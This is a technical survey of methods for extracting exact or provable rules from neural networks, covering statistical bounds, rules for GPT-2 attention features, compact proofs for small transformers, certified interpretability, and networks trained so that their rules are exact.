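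p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

| Inputs tested without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% |

The bound never reaches zero. A rule that fails once in 10,000 cases has a 90% chance of passing a 1,000-input test without a failure, but it will still fail about 100 times in a million uses.

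NeuroLogic's rule for English springers fits 892 out of 892 images, which would give a bound of 0.34%. However, these images appear to be springers that satisfy the "if" part. If so, the bound applies to how many springers the rule misses, not to how often it mistakes another animal for a springer. Bounding those mistakes would require a sample from all images with a nose, ears and legs.

The formula also requires new inputs that were not used to choose the rule. Prophecy's rule for the digit 2 had no exceptions among 917 training images, so the formula would put its failure rate below 0.33%. Its failure rate on held-out images was 5.34%, because the method had chosen the rule for being perfect on the training images. Choosing among many rules weakens the bound even on new data. If someone tests 10,000 candidate rules on the same 892 new inputs and keeps those without failures, the bound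 that holds for every kept rule at once is about 1.4%.

The bound applies only to inputs from the same source as the sample. Gamal El-Din and colleagues extracted rules from a network trained on 2018 income data from California. On Californian data from later years, the rules' accuracy on the inputs they covered fell by 1.6 percentage points on average. On data from Mississippi, Wyoming and West Virginia, accuracy fell by 3.9 points, and coverage fell from 90.1% to 85.8%.

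Another of their experiments compares sampling with proof. They took 2,485 MAGIC inputs that the rules covered and classified correctly, and added noise of up to 5% of each feature's standard deviation. With 20 random variations per input, the rules were still right 98.4% of the time. A worst-case calculation could guarantee an unchanged label for only 42.7% of the inputs. The true share of inputs that no such noise can affect lies between these figures, because random noise rarely produces the worst combination and the calculation is conservative.

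## Rules and proofs for transformers

Most of the networks discussed so far have a fixed number of inputs, so it is clear how many values a rule leaves free. Nearly all language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and combine information from all the tokens so far. The length of the sequence varies, so a rule about two tokens might leave two others free or a thousand.

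### Attention and learned features

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token. In GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, each list has 768 numbers. Every layer updates these lists in two stages. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, then a block of ordinary neurons, called an MLP, processes each token separately.

An attention head works in three steps:

1. Compare the current token with itself and with every earlier token, and give each of them a score.
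2. Raise e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divide the results by their total. This operation, called softmax, produces positive weights that add up to 1.
3. Calculate a value for each token and output the weighted average of the values.

The individual numbers in a token's list rarely have an obvious meaning, so many researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the list as a sum of learned patterns called features. The autoencoder usually has far more features than the list has numbers, but a penalty during training keeps most features at zero for any given token. The sum is close to the original list but not identical.

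Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) argue that this method is subjective and often incomplete, and they extract rules instead.

### Writing an attention feature as a sum over pairs

Friedman and colleagues use features on both sides of an attention head. Replacing each token's list with its sum of features leaves two kinds of numbers, both of which come directly from the weights:

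- match(q, k) is how much an earlier token's score rises when feature q is active at the current token and feature k is active at the earlier one.
- value(k) is how much feature k raises the output feature when its token receives attention.

Let f(k, i) be the activation of feature k at token i, and let t be the current token. The score of token i is then

score(i) = Σ f(q, t) × f(k, i) × match(q, k) (over all pairs of features q and k)

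Softmax turns the scores into weights w(i), and the activation of the output feature is

max(0, Σ w(i) × f(k, i) × value(k)) (over all tokens i and features k)

A pair with a positive match and a positive value gives a skip-gram rule, such as "[Canadian city] … speaks → English". The output feature, which makes "English" more likely, turns on when "speaks" comes anywhere after the name of a Canadian city.

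An absence rule comes from a feature that attracts attention but has a negative value. One feature in GPT-2's first layer turns on at "com" after "://", as at the end of a web address, but not if "twitter" also appears. The match with "com" is 0.097 for "twitter" and 0.079 for "://", and their values are −0.007 and 0.119. "Twitter" therefore turns the feature off mainly by taking attention away from "://", since its own value subtracts almost nothing.

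Some rules are counting rules, where the result depends on how often certain tokens occur. For example, another first-layer feature tends to be more active when the word "games" has appeared several times.

### How well the rules describe GPT-2

The input features come from an existing sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features, so each output feature has about 604 million possible pairs. Friedman and colleagues take the 100 features with the highest values and pair each with the 100 features at the current token that match it best. They rank these 10,000 pairs either by the product of match and value or by how strongly the output feature responds to small changes in the match, measured on a small set of texts. The top pairs, joined by "or", form the description of the output feature.

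The experiments covered 100 random features for each attention head in GPT-2 small. About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well. Ranking the rules by the measured response gave higher recall with fewer rules, but lower precision. Features in higher layers were generally harder to describe and needed more rules.

The test was easy in that it included few cases in which a rule could apply while the feature stays off. Half of the examples were the texts that activate the feature most. The other half were random texts in which the feature stays at zero, and random texts rarely contain the pattern. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which matters a lot for provable rules because they must never apply while the feature is off. A list of rules that never applied also counted as having 100% precision.

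Absence rules are common. For each output feature, Friedman and colleagues took the strongest pair and searched for a distractor, a feature that matches the current token better but has a negative value. In the first layer, they found one for "over a fourth" of the features according to the abstract and "over a third" according to the introduction. Across all layers, most features have a distractor, and the share grows in higher layers.

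These counts come from the weights, so they do not show how often a distractor matters in practice. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, point out that large weights can connect features that never occur together in real text. But for at least some skip-grams, between 5% and 25% of the texts that contained the pattern also contained its distractor, and the output feature was less active in those texts on average. Adding the distracting word to the start of other texts also lowered the activation, and adding more copies lowered it further.

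### How other tokens break a rule

The skip-gram rules predict that a feature is active whenever one of its pairs occurs, whatever else the text contains. A worst-case calculation shows why this prediction cannot be certain.

Suppose the matching token has a score of 5 and a value of 1. Every other token has a score of at most 3 and a value of at least −0.5. The output is lowest when all n other tokens are at these limits:

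(e⁵ × 1 − e³ × 0.5n) / (e⁵ + e³ × n) = (e² − 0.5n) / (e² + n)

| Other tokens | Smallest output |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.57 |
| 14 | 0.02 |
| 15 | −0.005 |
| 63 | −0.34 |
| 1,023 | −0.49 |

The rule "if the matching token is present, the output is positive" is therefore certain with up to 14 other tokens but fails with 15, even though no single token is stronger. Softmax gives every token a nonzero weight, so many weak tokens can together outweigh a strong one.

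Longer texts require a larger lead in score. With these values, the matching token's score must exceed the others by more than ln(n/2). That is 3.45 for a text of 64 tokens, the length Friedman and colleagues used, and 6.24 for 1,024 tokens, GPT-2's maximum input length.

The guarantee can fail in two ways, which correspond to absence and counting rules. A single distractor is enough to break it if its score is high. A distractor with a score of 7 and a value of −0.5 pulls the output down to −0.32 even when the only other token is the matching one. To be certain, a rule must exclude such tokens as well as require the matching one.

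If no distractor is present, whether the output is positive depends on how many tokens match. Each additional matching token can outweigh about 15 others, so in a text of 64 tokens the output is certain to be positive if at least 5 match. This is an M-of-N rule, the format that Towell and Shavlik used for single neurons.

In the first layer, a program could calculate the real limits by trying every vocabulary entry at every position and recording the highest score and the lowest value. This works because each token's list there depends only on the token and its position. In later layers, the list also depends on the text before the token, so no finite table of tokens and positions covers every case.

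Besides other tokens, the rules leave out additional features at the same two tokens, which also affect the score. Friedman and colleagues give the example of "If" and "then", which might match by meaning but have a negative match for position when they are far apart. The rules also ignore the part of each list that the sparse autoencoder fails to reproduce. A proof would have to bound all of these effects.

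### Proving the accuracy of small transformers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) were the first to use an explanation of a transformer's inner workings to prove something about its behavior on all inputs. They trained 151 transformers, each from a different random starting point, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. This is the Max-of-K task with K = 4. Each model has one attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 parameters. On average, the models are right for 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

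In all the models, the head gives larger numbers more attention and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its attention by about 3.4. If the largest number is 40 and the other three are all 39, the 40 still gets 53% of the attention. Four 39s would together get more attention than the 40, but this can't happen because the inputs never contain more than four numbers.

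A proof in this setting has two parts. One is a program that calculates a lower bound on the accuracy from a model's weights. The other is a mathematical argument that the program's result is correct for any weights. Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations the program needs. They created 102 versions, including these:

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy (average) |
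|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the mean+diff trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The proved accuracy works like coverage. The cubic proof guarantees the right answer for at least 95.31% of inputs. The models also answer nearly all the other inputs correctly, but the proof does not establish this.

The cubic proof is so named because the computation it needs grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. It only considers inputs with at most three different numbers. For example, the input (5, 9, 2, 7) has 9 as its largest number and 7 as its last. If the model answers 9 whether the remaining places contain only 5s, only 2s, or more copies of the 9 and 7, it also answers 9 for the original input. This works because attention takes a weighted average, so a mixture of 5s and 2s can't hurt the answer more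 than the worse of the two would alone. Considering only these inputs and reusing intermediate results makes the proof about four million times shorter than running every input.

Sub-cubic proofs also avoid checking all combinations of three numbers. They group all numbers well below the largest and assume the worst case within the group, which is only reasonable because small numbers get so little attention. They also bound some parts of the calculation separately, which loses the dependencies between them, as Thrun's intervals did. If one part of a sum is y and another is −y, with y between 0 and 10, their separate minimums add to −10 although the sum is always 0. The mean+diff trick reduces this loss by first moving the average effect of y from one part to the other. Here it doubled the accuracy the proof could guarantee.

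Shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds and required a more detailed explanation of the model. The bounds also depended on how well the explanation fit the model. Several of the proofs assume that a single pattern determines the attention scores. This pattern is on average about 620 times stronger than the next one, but the ratio varies between models, and the bounds were tighter for models with a higher ratio.

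Small unexplained effects were the main obstacle. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, and Gross and colleagues tried to shorten the proof further by replacing each matrix with its dominant pattern. Each replacement caused only a small error, but without knowing how the errors combine, they had to assume the worst case. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error and too loose to prove anything useful. Towell and Shavlik had a similar problem with the many near-zero weights of a single neuron, but in a deep network the errors can also grow from one layer to the next.

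Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel out in practice. They suggest replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of what typically happens. That might allow compact arguments about larger models, but the results would no longer be certain.

Later compact proofs cover more interesting tasks, but still only in small models. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), researchers have proved useful bounds for a transformer that learned modular addition, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, and for models of more general group operations. More detailed explanations again gave better bounds. People wrote all of these proofs by hand, which the paper calls the main bottleneck for larger models. The paper explores whether a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that can cover several layers at once,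 could supply the explanation instead.

Compact proofs can also help researchers choose between explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a case in which two research groups proposed contradictory mechanisms for the same kind of model for group operations, although both explanations looked valid. A proof gives each explanation a score, because a wrong or vague one leads to a weaker bound or a longer calculation. This is one reason Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs promising.

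### Guarantees for GPT-2

Researchers have obtained guarantees for larger language models by restricting the guarantees to a smaller set of inputs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, the 2026 paper that applies zonotopes to tiny regions around GPT-2's inputs, mainly examines whether a head's attention pattern stays the same within such a region, including whether the same token still receives the most attention.

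The method gets tighter bounds by using the fact that attention weights add up to 1. Suppose three tokens have weights of 0.5 to 0.7, 0.3 to 0.5, and 0.2 to 0.4. Taken separately, these ranges allow the first two tokens to tie at 0.5. But the three lower limits add up to 1, so the weights must be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first token has the largest weight.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* examines this question for two heads in GPT-2 small's first layer that earlier researchers had identified as duplicate-token heads, which attend to an earlier copy of the current word. On 60 unaltered sentences that repeat a name, one head behaved as expected in all 60 and the other in 36. When every number in the tokens' lists could change by up to 0.0005, the method certified the first head's pattern in all 60 sentences and the second head's in only one. Reading the attention on single sentences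 would not have shown how large this difference is.

These regions contain no other sentences, so the guarantee covers small numerical disturbances but no change of wording. A change of between 0.001 and 0.002 is only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, and at 0.002 the method could no longer certify either head.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, do consider changes of wording. They examine sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which imitate an MLP with readable features. For each word, they treat all its synonyms and everything between them as a continuous region of possible inputs. A verifier then runs the original layer and its replacement side by side on this region and computes an upper bound on how far their outputs can differ.

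For GPT-2's sparse autoencoder at layer 1, the proven difference was below 1 for each number in the list. That is not small, since changing the words alone shifts the numbers by similar amounts. The differences grow in later layers, and Ladner and Althoff argue that they become too large for meaningful interpretations. Attacks also found larger actual differences in later layers, so the verifier's weakness does not fully explain the increase.

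Training the autoencoder to account for the verifier's bounds reduced the proven difference at layer 6 by about 90%. But of the 20 most active features, only two or three were certain to remain in the top 20 when the wording changed. This may be partly due to GPT-2 itself, because swapping a single word for a synonym changed its next-word prediction in 21% of cases. A rule that uses these features could be true and still apply to one sentence but not to its paraphrase.

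The proofs cover one layer at a time. The verifier could not trace inputs through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff built the region for each layer from the activations that altered sentences produced there. The guarantee therefore holds only for a region around those activations.

The largest language model with a certificate that spans several layers appears to be GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* reports certificates for 41.1% of its test cases, at about 45 minutes per input. A search for counterexamples found none in 90.9% of cases, so the true share probably lies between these figures. These certificates are not strictly proofs, because the method estimates part of the error by sampling. Its only fully calculated results for GPT-2 are about the first layer.

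Bounds for isolated layers may scale to larger models. Ladner and Althoff also report results for other models, the largest of which is Gemma 2 2B, with about two billion parameters. None of these results is a rule of the form "if these features are active, that feature is active" that is guaranteed to hold for all texts.

### Should a rule name neurons or features?

Learned features became popular because single neurons seemed uninterpretable. In a 2023 OpenAI project, researchers could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons, even by their most generous measure. Many neurons responded to several unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts.

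Cammarata argues in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this explanation was wrong. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had started the earlier OpenAI project. The essay treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and notes that the figures depend on what counts as one job and on the cutoff below which activations are ignored.

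Some of the disagreement arises because some studies look at what activates a neuron and others at what it adds to the model's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026) examine both in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to questions about two unrelated topics, a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel. It makes the word "John" more likely in both cases, because the program is called John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

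A neuron can therefore be easier to use in a rule's antecedent than in its consequent. "If this neuron is strongly active, 'John' becomes more likely" is a short rule, but a rule for when the neuron becomes active has to list each unrelated situation that activates it, joined by "or".

Neurons also have an advantage in proofs because they are part of the network, so a proof about them needs no second network and has no reconstruction error to bound. Conditions on features can be exact too. Each feature is a ReLU neuron of the sparse autoencoder, so "feature 12 is on" is a linear inequality over the network's activations, like the conditions in Wurm's oblique rules. Reconstruction error enters only when a proof replaces the activations with the sum of the features, as Friedman and colleagues do. A proof that keeps the original activations avoids this error but must handle all 768 of them instead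 of a few readable features.

Sparse autoencoder features used to have an advantage over neurons because only a few features are active at once, which keeps rules short. Arora, Wu and colleagues found that MLP neurons are just as sparse as these features (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, 2026). Tigges, Kowal and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a Qwen model's expert blocks to zero, and the model's loss (its average prediction error) rose by only 2.9% (*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, 2026, a technical companion to Cammarata's essay).

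In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs to stay within the same 2.9% limit. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number of neurons needed rose about twentyfold. Rules that list every neuron that matters would therefore get longer as models grow.

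A proof also can't ignore the neurons left out just because their effect on the average loss is small. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in each layer. If each of the other 3,776 could change a sum by just 0.001, together they could change it by almost 3.8 in the worst case. The problem of small errors that Gross and colleagues encountered therefore remains even when the neurons are readable.

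A description can predict a neuron's activity well without being a rule that always holds. Tigges and colleagues wrote descriptions that predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron will fire, but the comparison was with random text, which contains few near misses. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used single neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally worked better than keyword searches but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

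With either unit, a condition needs to specify a range of activation strengths as well as the unit's name. Cammarata associates one neuron with the Titanic, but it also activates weakly for voyages in general and steam engines, so "active" and "strongly active" can mean different things. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) found a more extreme example for directions, the patterns of activation that features are supposed to represent. Adding the same learned direction to a language model's activations at four strengths made the model carry out four different tasks. A rule that only requires the direction to be present would treat all four as the same case.

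Neurons with explicit thresholds are therefore the better starting point for certain rules, because every condition then refers to a number the network itself computes. Features can still help people choose which rules to test and describe what a proved rule is about.

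## Networks trained so that their rules are exact

Most of the methods so far start from a network trained only for accuracy. Another option is to restrict the network before training so that a rule can state exactly what each part computes.

Ordinary training rarely produces neurons that can be read exactly as "on" or "off". In *Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal*, Li, Kratsios and colleagues (2026) trained networks to complete truth tables, in which every input is 0 or 1. In ordinary networks, only about 10% of the hidden neurons had at most two different activations across all inputs, so "on" and "off" cannot fully describe the rest. In their proposed design, each unit takes two inputs and applies one of the 16 possible logic gates. Training only changes which inputs and which gate a unit is likely to use, so every unit can be read exactly. This design was about as accurate as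 the ordinary networks.

### Filters small enough to list completely

*Neural Network-Based Rule Models with Truth Tables* (Benamira, Guérand and colleagues, 2023) presents TT-rules, a method that builds the network from filters, which are small networks that slide along the list of inputs. Each filter takes at most nine inputs at a time. Its inputs and output are all 0 or 1, but the numbers inside it can take any value. Nine such inputs have only 2⁹ = 512 combinations, so a program can run the filter on all of them and list the results.

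One of the paper's examples is a filter with four inputs, x₀ to x₃. It calculates a total from two layers of weights and outputs 1 if the total is above 0. For the input (0, 0, 0, 1), two of the hidden neurons affect the total. Their activations are 3 and 4 and their weights are −5 and 4, so the total is −15 + 16 = 1. The same calculation for the other inputs gives this table:

| Input (x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) | Total | Output |
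|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | −30 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | −40 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | −10 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 0, 1) | −9 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | −77 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 1, 1) | −76 | 0 |
| any of the eight with x₀ = 1 | −33 or lower | 0 |

The filter therefore fires exactly when x₃ is on and the other three inputs are off. For longer tables, a standard algorithm finds the shortest equivalent formula.

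Suppose the network's inputs are "male", "went to university", "married", "born in the US" and "born in the UK". The filter first sees the first four and then the last four, which gives two rules:

- It fires for someone who is not male, did not go to university, is not married and was born in the US.
- It fires for someone who did not go to university, is not married, was not born in the US and was born in the UK.

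The second rule can drop "not born in the US", because nobody is born in both countries. The shorter rule is certain for all real people, but not for every combination of zeros and ones.

To make a prediction, the network adds up the weights of the rules that apply. A single rule proves that its filter fires, but it doesn't prove the predicted class, because other rules can outweigh it. Proving the class requires applying the worst-case test from the section on single neurons to this final sum.

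One network that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000 has only four rules. Each can change the score by one point, and a positive score means "yes". The network is right 83.6% of the time, compared with 85.1% for a random forest, a model made of many decision trees. One rule can subtract a point depending on whether the person was born in Peru, Mexico or Nicaragua, and Benamira and colleagues warn that the network would probably perform poorly in South America. An approximate list of rules could have left out the one about birthplace, but these four rules are the whole network, so nothing else can influence the prediction.

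### Neurons that are formulas of many-valued logic

In Łukasiewicz logic, a statement can have any truth value between 0 (false) and 1 (true):

- not x = 1 − x
- x and y = max(0, x + y − 1)
- x or y = min(1, x + y)

For values of exactly 0 and 1, this is ordinary logic, but values in between can give surprising results. For example, if two statements each have a truth value of ½, joining them with "and" gives a statement with a truth value of 0.

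All three operations are weighted sums limited to the range from 0 to 1. A neuron computes the same kind of sum if its activation function is clip, the function from Wurm's hardness proof that limits a number to this range. Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, states when such a neuron is a logical formula. Every weight must be −1, 0 or 1. If p weights are 1 and n weights are −1, the bias determines the formula:

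- With a bias of 1 − p, the neuron joins its inputs with "and".
- With a bias of n, it joins them with "or".

In both cases, inputs with a weight of −1 are negated and inputs with a weight of 0 drop out.

A network for diagnosing heart disease contains the neuron

clip(1 − P − S − V)

where P is blood pressure, S is a change in the heart's electrical signal during exercise, and V is the number of narrowed vessels, all scaled to between 0 and 1. No weight is positive, so p is 0, and the bias of 1 equals 1 − p. The neuron is therefore the formula "not P and not S and not V". Adding the three negated values and subtracting 1 for each "and" confirms this: (1 − P) + (1 − S) + (1 − V) − 2 = 1 − P − S − V. For a patient with P = 0.27 and no other signs of disease, the formula has a truth value of 0.73.

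The neuron clip(x₂ + x₃ − x₁) does not meet the condition. It has two positive weights and one negative weight, so its bias would have to be −1 or 1, but it is 0. Leandro (2016), in *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction using Łukasiewicz Logics*, handles such neurons by splitting them into chains of two-input neurons in every possible way and keeping the formula closest to the original. Here there are three candidates, and each is wrong for one of the eight on/off inputs:

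| Candidate formula | Wrong at (x₁, x₂, x₃) |
|---|---|
| x₃ or (x₂ and not x₁) | (1, 0, 1) |
| not x₁ and (x₂ or x₃) | (1, 1, 1) |
| x₃ and (x₂ or not x₁) | (0, 1, 0) |

An M-of-N rule would have described this neuron exactly, because for on/off inputs it outputs 1 exactly when at least 2 of the 3 conditions "x₁ off", "x₂ on" and "x₃ on" hold. Any neuron with weights of −1, 0 and 1 and a whole-number bias b is an M-of-N rule for such inputs, with M = n + 1 − b. Leandro's condition accepts only M = N, where all the conditions must hold, and M = 1, where any one is enough.

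Training also has to produce whole-number weights. The 2026 paper compares three methods for doing this and adds shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the layer. The neuron where a shortcut rejoins the network adds two values with weights of 1, so it computes "and" if its bias is −1 and "or" if its bias is 0. On the heart disease data, one training method reached whole-number weights in 9 of 10 runs with shortcuts and in none without them. On breast cancer data, the same method failed in all 10 runs even with shortcuts.

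### Rules for any number of objects

The rules above are about a fixed list of inputs. Neural NP4G, a method from *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* (Hara and Watanabe, 2026), learns rules about families and graphs of any size, such as "x has a father" or "a path of at most six edges leads from x to y". It applies the same small circuit to every object or pair of objects, and the circuit collects information from the other objects.

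Neural NP4G prevents many irrelevant objects from outweighing a relevant one, as weak tokens can in a transformer. It turns the numbers that describe each object, called its state, into −1 or +1 after every step. An object with state s then contributes

max(0, R × σ(4s) − ½)

where σ is the sigmoid and R is 1 if the object has the required relation to x and 0 if it does not. If R is 0, the contribution is 0. If s is −1, σ(−4) is about 0.018, so the contribution is again 0. Only a related object with s = +1 contributes anything, and it contributes σ(4) − ½, or about 0.482. A million irrelevant objects therefore add exactly nothing.

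To extract a formula, a program uses interval arithmetic to prove that each contribution is either exactly zero or strictly positive. It then calculates the circuit's output separately for every logical case. When the circuit counts objects, it caps the total at 8, and 17 contributing objects are enough to reach that cap. The cases 0 through 16 and "17 or more" therefore cover graphs of every size.

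The rule "x has a father" needs only two cases. In one of the trained circuits, the object's state has four parts:

| | No father | Father |
|---|---|---|
| Part 1 before the cut-off | 7.64 | 7.73 |
| Part 2 before the cut-off | 3.60 | 5.92 |
| Part 3 before the cut-off | 0.0047 | −8.01 |
| Part 4 before the cut-off | 0.15 | −7.12 |
| State after the cut-off | +1, +1, +1, +1 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| Final sum | −8.44 | 15.39 |

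The final sum is 2.32s₁ + 2.32s₂ − 4.79s₃ − 7.13s₄ − 1.16, and the circuit outputs "yes" if the sum is zero or greater. The extracted formula is therefore "there is a y who is the father of x".

Extracted formulas can be much longer than necessary. Over ten training attempts, the formulas for "x is next to a red object" ranged from 34 to 355,428 characters, although all ten simplified to the same 34-character formula.

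A second program checks whether the extracted formula is equivalent to the rule the circuit was supposed to learn. For the types of formulas the program supports, any disagreement would also appear in one of a limited number of small examples, so it can check all of those examples. This step requires knowing the target rule in advance, but the extraction does not.

Hara and Watanabe tested the method on 14 tasks, with ten attempts at each. It learned a provably correct circuit at least once for every task, succeeding in 74 of 100 attempts at the ten primary tasks and 22 of 40 attempts at the four auxiliary tasks, some of which supplied building blocks for the others.

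The proofs exposed mistakes that testing had missed. In 108 of the 140 attempts, the circuit made no errors on the validation and test data, but the checker could prove only 96 of these circuits correct. Hara and Watanabe later found that at least two of the other 12 were wrong. These circuits were supposed to recognise objects with exactly one or two outgoing edges, but they also required the graph to contain a non-red object, so they fail when every object is red. The test graphs had at least ten objects, each red with a probability of one quarter, so an all-red graph would appear at most about once in a million draws.

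### Exact numbers and rounded numbers

The proofs for Neural NP4G assume exact real numbers. According to *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026), a guarantee must account for rounding both in the network's own computation and in the program that checks it. Hara and Watanabe's checker covers its own rounding by lowering every lower limit and raising every upper limit after each operation, but it does not cover rounding when the circuit itself runs.

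In the circuit for "x has a father", part 3 of the state is only 0.0047 above zero when x has no father. If rounding pushed it below zero, the final sum would change from −8.44 to about 1.14, and the circuit would give the wrong answer. Rounding errors for numbers of this size are normally around a millionth, so a wrong answer is very unlikely, but the proof does not rule it out.

Murray searched for actual failures in three image classifiers, using a checker that certifies that small changes to an image cannot alter its label. The checker's arithmetic was exact, but it treated the network's arithmetic as exact too. Murray found false certificates for all three networks, though only for changes whose total size was between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. Murray found none at the sizes people normally test, 0.141 to 0.3.

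Someone who controls the weights can make the problem much worse. Murray added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and subtracted the effect in the next layer. The two changes almost cancel in exact arithmetic, but rounding such large numbers introduces large errors. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, yet at least 24 of 9,549 certificates were false. To fix this, Murray calculates an upper limit on the rounding error and certifies an image only if the network's margin is large enough to absorb it. This lost few certificates on most of the networks tested.

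The other two designs are less vulnerable to rounding errors. A truth table records a filter's outputs on a particular computer, including any rounding, and the finished system can use the table instead of running the filter. In a Łukasiewicz network with on/off inputs, every sum is a small whole number, so computers calculate it exactly regardless of the order of addition. In the common single-precision format, such sums are exact up to 2²⁴, or about 17 million. Fractional inputs such as 0.27 can still cause rounding errors.

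### What the restrictions cost

TT-rules loses little accuracy. The table compares its large version with an ordinary deep network and with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

| Dataset | Measure | TT-rules | Deep network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | error (lower is better) | 0.394 | 0.492 | 0.532 |
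| Reoffending | AUC | 0.742 | 0.732 | 0.736 |
| Income | AUC | 0.906 | 0.902 | 0.913 |
| Credit risk | AUC | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.802 |
| Diabetes patients | accuracy | 58.4% | 60.3% | 59.1% |

TT-rules did clearly worse than the deep network only on the diabetes data, by 1.9 percentage points. The comparison with XGBoost may make TT-rules look better than it is, because XGBoost did worse on house prices than a single decision tree (0.514), which suggests that its settings were poor.

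Keeping the rules short reduces accuracy further. On the credit data, the large version has 807 rules with a total size of 103,763, which is far too long to read. The small version has 82 rules with a total size of 574, and its accuracy is 72.7%, compared with 73.3% for the large version. On the reoffending data, the small version is 2.3 points less accurate than the large one. Both versions also merge filters whose outputs almost always agree. The rules then exactly describe the merged model, which can differ slightly from the trained network.

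Łukasiewicz networks lose much more accuracy, although Leandro does not report results for unrestricted networks. On the heart disease data, the best of the three training methods averaged 60.7% accuracy, while a model that always gives the same answer scores 60.0%. The paper presents a heart disease formula with 85.0% accuracy, but it cannot come from the main comparison, where all ten runs with that training method scored exactly 60.0%. On MONK-3, an artificial puzzle, one run produced an exact formula with 97.2% accuracy, but the average was 71.4%.

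The 2016 paper shows a conflict between accuracy and exactness. Two short formulas distinguished edible from poisonous mushrooms with 98.9% and 99.2% accuracy. A network with 100% accuracy contained neurons that failed the condition. Leandro found that such neurons became more common as the required accuracy rose.

The main drawback of Neural NP4G is that training can fail. Hara and Watanabe compare Neural NP4G with published results for Neural Logic Machines, which use ordinary small networks to combine relations.

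| Task | Neural NP4G, proved correct | Neural Logic Machines, training succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Uncle | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Maternal great-uncle | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Path of at most four edges | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Path of at most six edges | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| All ten primary tasks | 74 of 100 | 86 of 100 |

The second column counts attempts that reached a low training error, which is easier than obtaining a proof. The two methods also used different data. Some failures are due to the checker, which extracted a formula in 26 of the 44 unsuccessful attempts but could not compare it with the target.

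In a separate experiment with two simple tasks, feeding counterexamples back into training raised the number of proved circuits from 5 to 8 out of 10 on one task and from 2 to 5 out of 10 on the other.

The range of tasks is also narrow. The experiments specify which operations a circuit can use and which earlier circuits it must build on, and each call to a circuit passes through only one hidden layer.

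### Is an exact rule for a weaker model worth more?

Leandro cites Rudin's argument that people should make high-stakes decisions with inherently interpretable models instead of explaining a black box afterwards. An approximate explanation can be wrong without anyone noticing. On this view, an exact rule for a weaker model can be worth more than a rough rule for a stronger one.

The results for TT-rules support this argument. TT-rules was at most 1.9 percentage points less accurate than a deep network, whereas the approximate rules that ECLAIRE extracted from ordinary networks disagreed with those networks on 5% to 44% of test inputs. The datasets differ, but losing two points of accuracy to remove disagreements of that size seems worthwhile when people need to check individual decisions.

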